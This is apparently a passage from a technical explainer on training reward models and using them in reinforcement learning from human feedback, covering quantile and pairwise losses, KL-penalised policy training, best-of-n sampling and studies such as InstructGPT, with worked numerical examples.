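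For example, a model might be trained to predict the 25th percentile of ten ratings, five of 1 and five of 5. The loss is 0.75 for each point a guess is too high and 0.25 for each point it is too low. A guess of 3 is 2 points too high for half the ratings and 2 points too low for the rest, so its total loss is 5 × 2 × 0.75 + 5 × 2 × 0.25 = 10. A guess of 1 is right for half the ratings and 4 points too low for the rest, so its total loss is 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5, and the model learns to predict 1. If the two weights are swapped to train for the 75th percentile, it learns to predict 5.

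On RewardBench, leaving out one part of the test, Dorka's model scored 91.2 and ArmoRM scored 90.8, so predicting quantiles made little difference to the choice between responses. The main benefit of predicting quantiles is that developers can penalise responses that some people would hate. Dorka trained one assistant on the average predicted reward and another on a formula that gives extra weight to low predicted scores. The second assistant's responses had higher predicted scores at the low end and about the same average. But the scores came from the reward model used in training, and nobody checked whether the worst responses had improved.

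Quantile models can make impossible predictions, such as a 30th percentile that is higher than the 40th. Wang and colleagues avoid this in *Diffusion Reward Models* with a method borrowed from image generators. Their model starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps, using the hidden state, until they form one plausible set of scores for the response. It does this 32 times, and the resulting sets of scores together approximate the distribution.

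The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on the five newer tests, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, which uses the same training data and language model. A model that predicts a simple bell curve scored 66.1, so predicting a more flexible shape added little to accuracy. A conventional reward model of similar size, with a different language model and training data, scored 76.9. The language model and training data therefore seem to matter more than the choice of output layer.

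The researchers also compared the predicted distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. On helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the real ones, compared with 1.03 points if every response were assigned the same overall distribution. On correctness, the diffusion model did better on that measure but worse on two others. It predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those on which annotators differed by no more than a point, so it is only a rough guide to any single response.

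The model's certainty about a comparison can help in deciding when to ask a person. The model was 80.8% accurate on all the helpfulness comparisons, and 88.1% accurate when the researchers set aside the 30% it was least certain about.

### Pretraining on votes

Websites have collected millions of votes on answers and comments. Askell and colleagues used these votes to add a stage of training between language-model pretraining and training on annotators' ratings.

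The researchers took 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes therefore scored 3, and one with 63 scored 6. They added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, also ranked by votes, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, counting the restored text as better.

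The researchers then fine-tuned the models on smaller datasets about summaries, everyday common sense and ethics. With only 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

Training the model only to score the better text higher often left it worse off than skipping the stage. Adding ordinary word prediction on the better text fixed this, perhaps because it kept the model from relying on trivial features such as length. The researchers also found that teaching the model to label each text "good" or "bad", rather than to rank the two, raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a detailed ranking learned from one website may have to be unlearned for the next task, and a small experiment with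 artificial rankings supported this explanation.

Website users vote without instructions, and the value of their votes as training data depends on the site. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of the same language model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different site. The Stack Exchange copy scored 84.4 on RewardBench, the Reddit copy 77.0 and the Quora copy 69.0. A copy trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so what it learned there carried over to other subjects.

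The WorldPM researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. What improved depended on the test:

| Kind of test | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Picking the correct answer in code, mathematics and science | None for the 1.5-billion model, mixed for the 7-billion model, consistent improvement for the 72-billion model |
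| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No clear improvement at any size |

The researchers think style explains part of the last result. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the judges in the tests still favoured long answers. After they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no gain. Style also can't explain the flat results on HelpSteer2's ratings, because the adjustment hardly changed them. A simpler possibility is that Stack Exchange voters and paid annotators want different things, in which case more votes would not help.

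Even so, WorldPM was a good starting point for learning from annotators, especially when there were few ratings. For the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised accuracy on pairs of mathematics answers from 69.9% to 77.2%. With a dataset of about 800,000 comparisons, the gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%. Accuracy at predicting people's choices rose by only about 2 points with the small dataset and 1 point with the large one.

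### Scoring web documents

Developers use much the same method to choose the web pages from which a language model first learns to predict words. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. A large language model rated a sample of pages for educational value, a much smaller model learned to predict those ratings, and the developers kept every page with a predicted score above a threshold. The small model made it practical to score billions of pages. Language models trained on FineWeb-Edu did as well on a broad knowledge exam as models trained on about eight times as much text from the next-best open dataset.

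A single score causes the same problem for documents as for responses. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours history and science over business, travel and entertainment, and a careful legal analysis may score low because it doesn't read like a lesson. Idahl and colleagues instead trained small models to label 18 properties, including reasoning, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. They have published labels for more than three billion documents so that developers can set their own criteria.

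Training a language model repeatedly on a small set of filtered text can work better than training it once on more varied, unfiltered text. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, scored about 500 million German web pages for coherence, information and educational quality, and kept the roughly 5% that passed all three filters. They trained one small language model on this text, repeated 3.6 times, and another on the same total amount of randomly chosen text without repetition. The model trained on filtered text averaged 39.2 on six tests, compared with 34.4 for the other.

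But a poor filter can do harm. A model trained on a German dataset filtered by another group scored 33.1, below the model trained on the random selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that group used to rate and classify the pages. But those pages were also much shorter on average, and training went through them 4.8 times, so the filter may not be the only cause.

Errors in a predicted score do less damage in a filter than in a reward, because a filter can only choose among existing pages, and the people who wrote them were not trying to score well on the classifier. A filter that keeps 5% of pages can make any kind of page at most 20 times as common, which corresponds to a KL divergence of ln(20), or about 3.0. If one page in a million has an odd feature that makes the classifier score it too highly, at most one in 50,000 will have it after filtering.

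A policy generates new texts, and training makes whatever scores well more likely in the next round. If an odd feature earns a high reward, a policy that at first produces it in one in a million responses could end up producing it in nearly all of them.

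## Is it better to rate single texts or to compare two?

Many developers ask annotators which of two responses is better instead of asking them to rate each one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a chat model already in production, uses reward models trained on such comparisons. Developers choose separately what annotators should record and which loss the reward model should minimise. They can collect ratings and still train on pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, but they can't turn a comparison back into ratings.

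### The Bradley-Terry loss

A rating gives the model a number to predict, but a comparison only gives it a winner. The usual solution is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model scores each response separately, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

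loss = −ln P(preferred response beats the other)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if the preferred response is 1 point below. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the model assigned more probability to the wrong choice.

The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, and the model adds 10 to every score for this prompt. The gap is still 12 − 11 = 1, so the probability and the loss stay the same. This works for any constant, and each prompt can have a different one. Scores of 12 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore don't show which response is better.

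In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that their best Bradley-Terry model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and that a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. Their regression models' scores mostly stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the ratings. A developer can set a cutoff on the regression scores to keep only good responses, but can use the Bradley-Terry scores only to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

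The missing level does no harm in principle for reinforcement learning. A policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change which is best. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that this still holds when training includes a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy.

### What each kind of label leaves out

With ratings, a developer can tell when both responses are bad. An example in the HelpSteer2-Preference instructions asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If an annotator had to choose, one wrong answer would win and training would raise its score, whereas rating both responses 0 would record that both had failed. Wang and colleagues let annotators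 mark such pairs as "Neither response is valid", but left those judgements out of the training data, so the reward model could not learn from them that both responses were bad.

Comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale. A strict annotator who never gives more than 3 and a generous one who never gives less than 3 can still agree on which response is better. Comparisons can also separate responses that get the same rating on a five-point scale. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases.

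Good ratings are also scarcer than comparisons, according to *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), because fine-grained scores need more labour and precise instructions. But users can rate an answer without seeing a second one. When a prompt has many responses, rating each one also takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair, since ten responses form 45 pairs.

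### Translations: ratings did better

After the disappointing eBay star ratings, Kreutzer worked on a second study to test whether more reliable human judgements would improve a translation system. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations separately on a five-point scale. Another group of 14 compared the two translations of each sentence and could answer that they had no preference. Both groups saw some items twice, so the researchers could check whether each person gave the same answer both times.

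The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α:

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising | 0.28 | – |
| After dropping inconsistent annotators | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| After dropping disputed items instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same annotator, second time | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Standardising means subtracting each annotator's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings, so that a strict person's 3 can count as much as a generous person's 4. This raised agreement on the ratings, and comparisons have no equivalent step. The filtered ratings in the table are also standardised.

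People who compared translations seemed more consistent with themselves than people who rated them singly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dropping inconsistent annotators favoured ratings, though it left only eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 people who made comparisons. Dropping the most disputed items slightly favoured comparisons. The students found comparing a little easier than rating (5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 is very easy), but struggled when both translations were similar or similarly bad. Those who rated single translations had trouble weighing different kinds of error, especially in a long sentence with one serious mistake.

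Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the standardised ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. There were too few human judgements to train on alone, so most training batches came from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. The researchers tested the models by correlating their scores for 1,314 new translations with the number of edits needed to turn each one into a human translation. The size of the correlation was 0.22 for the regression model and 0.13 for the Bradley-Terry model. When they used only the more consistent annotators, it rose to 0.23 for the regression model and stayed at 0.13 for the Bradley-Terry model.

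Unreliable comparisons can't fully explain this gap. When the researchers replaced the students' judgements with an automatic score, regression still did better, at 0.26 against 0.13. The test may have favoured regression, because it ranked translations of different sentences together and the Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to make scores comparable across sentences.

The last step was to train the translation system by reinforcement learning. The system had learned from general text and scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. It reached 28.1 with the regression model as its reward and 27.8 with the Bradley-Terry model. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, with no reward model, gave 27.5. A gain of more than 1 BLEU from so few human judgements is encouraging, although the automatic scores in the reward model's training data may have contributed to it. By comparison, training on human translations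 of TED talks raised the score by as much as 7 BLEU. The researchers measured the results only with automatic scores, so it is unclear whether readers would have noticed regression's 0.3-point advantage.

### Summaries: pairs did better

Böhm and colleagues, whose learned reward matched human ratings of news summaries better than ROUGE did, found a small advantage for the pairwise loss. They derived all their comparisons from ratings, so both losses used the same human judgements. Each of their 500 articles had five rated summaries, which make ten pairs, and the summary with the higher average rating won each pair.

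The best reward model used BERT, a language model from 2018, to represent the article and the summary, with a small trainable network on top. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505 with the pairwise loss and 0.487 with squared error. Of the summaries it classified as good, 55.6% were good by the annotators' standard with the pairwise loss and 54.4% with squared error. The pairwise loss gave a rank correlation 0.007 to 0.059 higher in all six neural designs tested. The choice of text encoder mattered much more, as replacing an older encoder with BERT raised the rank correlation from 0.318 to 0.505.

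The researchers used the best pairwise model to train two summarisers, one of which selects sentences from the article. Five people rated this summariser's summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two existing systems trained with ROUGE. These systems also differ in design, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in ratings.

A second experiment changed only the reward. The researchers took a summariser that selects sentences and then rephrases them, and trained the selecting part with either ROUGE or the learned reward. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles. The version trained with the learned reward had an average rating of 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the ROUGE version, and was rated higher on 75% of the articles. It also repeated itself less often. But both versions were prone to factual errors in the rephrasing,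 which was not trained with either reward. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had turned up late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

This is good evidence for learning a reward from people instead of using ROUGE. It doesn't show that the pairwise loss produces better summarisers, because nobody trained a summariser with the regression model for comparison.

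### The same responses, rated and compared

For a fairer test with a modern language model, Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 responses, which have both ratings and comparisons. Each comparison has a strength from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The plain Bradley-Terry loss does not use this strength, so they also tried two ways of including it.

The margin loss, which Meta had used for its Llama 2 models, subtracts the strength from the score gap before calculating the probability. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data:

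margin loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(gap − strength))]

scaled loss = strength × ordinary loss

For a pair with a strength of 3, the losses are:

| Preferred score minus other score | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

For a pair with a preference strength of 3, the margin loss is high even when the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 1, because it requires a gap of about 3 points or more. The scaled loss has no such requirement. It gives the most weight to the clearest preferences, which annotators are less likely to get wrong.

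Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B with each loss and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
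| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons scored almost the same on RewardBench, at 93.0 and 92.7. The researchers tried several learning rates and chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, so such a small difference may not hold up on another test. The amount of data also differed, because filtering removed roughly 30% of the comparisons, while the regression models used all of the rated responses.

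Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the highest RewardBench score, 93.7. The second stage seems to have helped because the comparisons contained new information. When the researchers made pairs from the old ratings instead, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. The reverse order gave 92.2, perhaps because the Bradley-Terry scores were so far from the 0-to-4 rating scale that the second stage began with very large errors. When the researchers removed training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, so the gain from combining the two kinds of label may be smaller than it looks.

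A model can also read both responses together and pick the better one, without scoring either. This did worse here, at 90.0, and training the model to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing lowered the result to 88.1. *CharacterFlywheel* uses such a model only to evaluate the assistant. A separate model, which scores single responses, guides the assistant's reinforcement learning.

### The assistant trained with the combined model

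Wang and colleagues moved their best model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them. This raised the model's RewardBench score to 94.1, which put it first on the public leaderboard in October 2024. They then used this reward model to train another copy of Llama 3.1 70B as an assistant with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the assistant's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 55.7% to 85.0%, as judged by a newer GPT-4 model. Its score on AlpacaEval, which also uses a GPT-4 judge but corrects for answer length, rose from 38.1 to 57.6. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. The assistant's answers also grew by about 27%, to an average of 2,200 characters. The evaluation included no human preferences.

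The improvement also depended on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. With PPO instead, the same reward model gave an Arena Hard score of only 58.6. The researchers also ran PPO with an older regression model trained on HelpSteer2, which gave 49.3. But that model was built on an earlier version of Llama, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using ratings rather than comparisons. Nobody trained an assistant with the matched regression model, which had scored 93.0.

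Some evidence suggests that collecting comparisons is better than deriving them from ratings. The researchers trained two assistants directly on pairs, without a reward model. On Arena Hard, the assistant trained on the annotators' comparisons scored 52.8, and the one trained on converted ratings scored 47.7. The original model scored 55.7, so both kinds of training lowered the score, but the comparisons lowered it less. On AlpacaEval, the two assistants scored 40.4 and 32.6, respectively.

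### Learning how much better "much better" is

The margin and scaled losses depend on numbers that someone has to choose. Counting "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1 assumes that the first preference is three times as strong as the second. In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues proposed learning these differences from the data by applying the ordered-logit model to the gap between two scores rather than to the score of a single text.

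Suppose the thresholds on the positive side are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values for when the other response is better. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, and a gap above 3 corresponds to "much better". If A scores 2 points more than B, the model gives these probabilities:

| Annotator's answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is much better | 0.27 |
| A is better | 0.35 |
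| A is slightly better | 0.20 |
| A tie, or B is better | 0.18 |

Training needs a penalty on large thresholds. Without one, a model that already puts every pair in the right interval could keep reducing its loss by scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor.

The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. They compared the new method with the margin loss, the scaled loss and a method that assigns a fixed probability to each strength. The version with matching positive and negative thresholds had the best average in seven of the 12 cases. For example, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3 on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 for the margin loss. With another model, Zephyr, it scored 76.8, compared with 80.7 for the method with fixed probabilities. Each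 result comes from a single training run, so the method looks promising but not reliably better.

Learning the thresholds helped more with predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the annotators' answer to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with an older loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, did so 48.7% of the time.

They also report that the model made fewer and much smaller mistakes than with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, the number of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap on those pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also discourages large scores. A model whose scores are closer together will have smaller gaps even when it is equally confident.

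### Why the results differ

Lee and colleagues offered an explanation for these mixed results in September 2026. They considered a developer who already has numerical ratings and can train a model to predict either the ratings or the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Each rating has a part that depends on the response, a part that depends only on the prompt, and random noise. Taking differences cancels the part that depends only on the prompt.

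Suppose a model can use just one feature, the number of useful facts in a response, and each fact is really worth one point. Annotators rate two answers about a recipe fairly but are harsh on a tax question, and take 3 points off both answers:

| Response | Useful facts | Fair rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, first answer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Recipe, second answer | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tax, first answer | 2 | 4 | 1 |
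| Tax, second answer | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The line that best fits the actual ratings is

predicted rating = 3.5 − 0.5 × number of facts.

The model has learned that useful facts make an answer worse, because the prompt with the harsher ratings happened to have the more informative answers. Within each prompt, however, one extra fact raises the rating by exactly 1 point, so a model trained on the differences in rating between answers to the same prompt learns the correct value.

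The harsh ratings distort regression only when the model can't account for them, so a more capable model might avoid this mistake without using differences. If it could recognise tax questions and learn that they get lower ratings, it could predict all four ratings exactly and still give each fact its proper value.

However, the difference between two ratings contains the random errors of both, so its error variance is twice that of a single rating when the errors are independent. And if both answers to each prompt contain the same number of facts, the differences cannot be used to estimate how much a fact affects the rating. Regression on the single ratings could still estimate this by comparing answers to different prompts, provided that the annotators were equally strict on those prompts.

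Lee and colleagues showed this trade-off in a simulation where the responses to a prompt rarely differed in the feature that mattered. Regression on the ratings chose better responses when there was no prompt-specific disturbance, but regression on differences did better once the disturbance grew large enough. Their mathematical results also show that neither method is always better for models that add up weighted features.

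They also tested both methods on real language-model responses, using scores from existing reward models instead of human ratings. They generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained simple linear models on 800 of the prompts. They measured regret, the difference in score between the best available response and the one the linear model picked. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, training on differences clearly gave lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%.

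The models in these experiments were trained with squared error to predict the size of a rating difference, and the researchers leave open whether the same trade-off applies to the Bradley-Terry loss. Human-annotated datasets also have far fewer responses per prompt than these experiments used. HelpSteer2 has only two, and reward models trained on it with regression and with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss scored within 0.3 points of each other.

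## How do predicted ratings train an assistant?

Training against a reward model has two aims that pull in different directions. The policy should write responses with high predicted ratings, but it should also stay close to the reference policy, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable. Developers combine both aims in one quantity and train the policy to make it as large as possible:

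objective = average predicted reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The developer chooses the number β (beta). A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it move further to increase its reward.

### The best policy for a given β

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. The reward model predicts a rating of 4 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C.

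To find the best policy, consider a small shift of probability towards one response. Per unit of probability, the objective changes by

predicted reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) − β.

The final β is the same for every response, so it cancels when probability moves from one response to another. If the rest of the expression were larger for A than for B, moving a little probability from B to A would raise the objective. At the best policy no such move can help, so the expression must have the same value for all three responses. Rearranging gives

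new probability = starting probability × e^(predicted reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of these products over all the responses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the example works out as follows:

| Response | Starting probability | Predicted rating | Starting probability × e^rating | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 27.30 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.49 | 2 | 3.62 | 0.11 |
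| C | 0.01 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 32.40 | 1.00 |

C has the highest rating but remains unlikely because its probability started at 0.01. The average predicted rating rises from 3.03 to 3.82 at a KL divergence of 0.34, so the objective is 3.82 − 0.34 = 3.48. A policy that always wrote A would have an objective of 4 − 0.69 = 3.31. One that always wrote C would get a rating of 5, but its KL divergence of 4.61 would reduce the objective to 0.39.

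The formula multiplies each response's starting probability, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy would stay at zero. Language models give almost every text some probability, but a good response may start out so unlikely that it is never sampled during training.

### Sample, score, compare, update

Developers can't apply the formula directly, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible response. Instead, they approach the solution in small steps. After the reward model has scored a batch of the policy's responses, the training software subtracts a penalty from each score, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries:

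reward = predicted reward − β × ln(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference policy)

Averaged over the policy's responses, this penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

Next, the software calculates each response's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds what the policy would usually get for that prompt. The update rule, in Lambert's chapter on reinforcement learning, is

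change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of ln(probability of the response).

The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that response more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods.

At the start of the example, the average reward is 3.03, so the advantages are 0.97 for A, −1.03 for B and 1.97 for C. C is reinforced most strongly when it is sampled, but there is a 37% chance that 100 sampled responses won't include it, so most of the early change comes from A and B. As A becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the solution, the penalties for A, B and C are 0.52, −1.48 and 1.52, so each response has a reward of 3.48 after its penalty is subtracted. All the advantages are then zero, and on average the updates no longer change the policy.

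According to Lambert, the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of updates. REINFORCE, the simplest, takes each response's reward and subtracts an average of other rewards, such as those for the other responses to the same prompt. It needs only the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the reference policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a value model, which estimates at each token how much reward the response will eventually earn. The reward model scores only the finished text, and these estimates help identify which parts of the response contributed to that score. The value model is usually another large language model, so PPO takes more memory than methods without one. PPO also limits the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, before the policy generates new responses.

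Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Lambert says that GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks, but that the data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Choosing the best of several responses

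A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In the example, best-of-4 would return A 90% of the time, B 6% and C 4%. It would return B only if all four responses were B.

Picking the best response also shifts the distribution of responses away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of

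ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n.

This gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. The formula is exact if no two responses tie, and otherwise gives an upper limit. The example has only three possible responses, so ties are common and the actual figure for best-of-4 is 0.46.

Best-of-n is easy to set up, but it requires generating n responses every time someone uses the assistant, whereas reinforcement learning does most of the extra computation during training. Best-of-n also can't shift the responses far from the original model's, since a KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 responses to every prompt.

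Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, is useful for comparing rewards because it needs no further training run. Stiennon and colleagues used it to select summaries by ROUGE and by their learned reward models. As n grew, the quality of summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than that of summaries selected by the reward models.

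### Why the scale of the reward matters

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all would change nothing. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. If the ratings in the example were out of 10 instead of 5, making the predictions 8, 4 and 10, C's final probability would be 0.13 instead of 0.05 with β still at 1. Doubling the ratings has the same effect as halving β. Adding 10 to every rating would make no difference, because it multiplies every product, and therefore Z, by the same number.

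A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores has to choose β again. The gaps between scores also determine how training changes the policy. If a reward model gives a large bonus for a friendly tone and a small one for a correct date, training will mostly change the tone, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, but also information about how much better a response was. If four responses to one prompt score 5, 1, 1 and 1, and four responses to another score 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0, the best response in each group has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have −0.5. The difference of 0.1 may be an error in the reward, yet it affects training as much as the difference of 4.

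*Rufus-Air* tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation while training a model to answer questions by searching the web. The reward came from a language model that compared each answer with the correct one and sometimes graded the same answer differently. With the division, the trained model scored between 49.7 and 58.7 on held-out questions over the course of training. A run that only subtracted the average scored between 55.8 and 64.8 and was ahead at every comparison. This was a single pair of runs, but the result fits the explanation that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise.

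### Summaries, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers on 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had written short summaries. They started with a model that imitated these summaries, trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons and then used PPO. They repeated the process, sending annotators large batches that included summaries from newer policies.

Annotators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the original authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 percentage points, but annotators still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time. That policy also summarised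 news articles well without any training on news.

Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. The researchers could not afford to test whether the annotators' time would have been better spent writing good summaries for a model to imitate. They found that too much training against the reward model made summaries worse.

### InstructGPT, 2022

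Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general requests. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for imitation, 33,000 with ranked responses for the reward model, and 31,000 with no human labels for reinforcement learning.

Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses quickly yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt in the same update solved this. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training the largest reward models could be unstable.

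Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, which gives the scores a convenient reference point.

Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

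Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers largely fixed this by mixing in ordinary word prediction on GPT-3's original training text, and the change hardly affected annotators' preferences. A KL penalty alone had not been enough to preserve these abilities.

Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of new annotators with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose judgements they had trained on. The preference for InstructGPT therefore extended beyond the people who had supplied its training data, though both groups came from the same suppliers.

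### Fresh labels every week

Both projects collected some judgements of newer policies' responses, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from models trained by imitation. This becomes a problem as the policy improves, because the reward model was trained on few responses as good as those it now scores. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had crowd workers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

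The workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The data came in three parts:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A starting model with 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 |
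| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies retrained each week | 22,000 | none |

Better responses were harder for the final reward model to tell apart. Its accuracy on new comparisons was 74% for responses from the starting model, 70% for those from best-of-n and 67% for those from the weekly policies.

The assistant trained on all three parts was clearly the most popular with crowd workers, but it also had more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test with two sets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, one entirely from the starting model and the other with about 15,000 from each of the three parts. Crowd workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixed set. This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful for training, but the mixed set included best-of-n data, so the test doesn't isolate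 the benefit of weekly updates.

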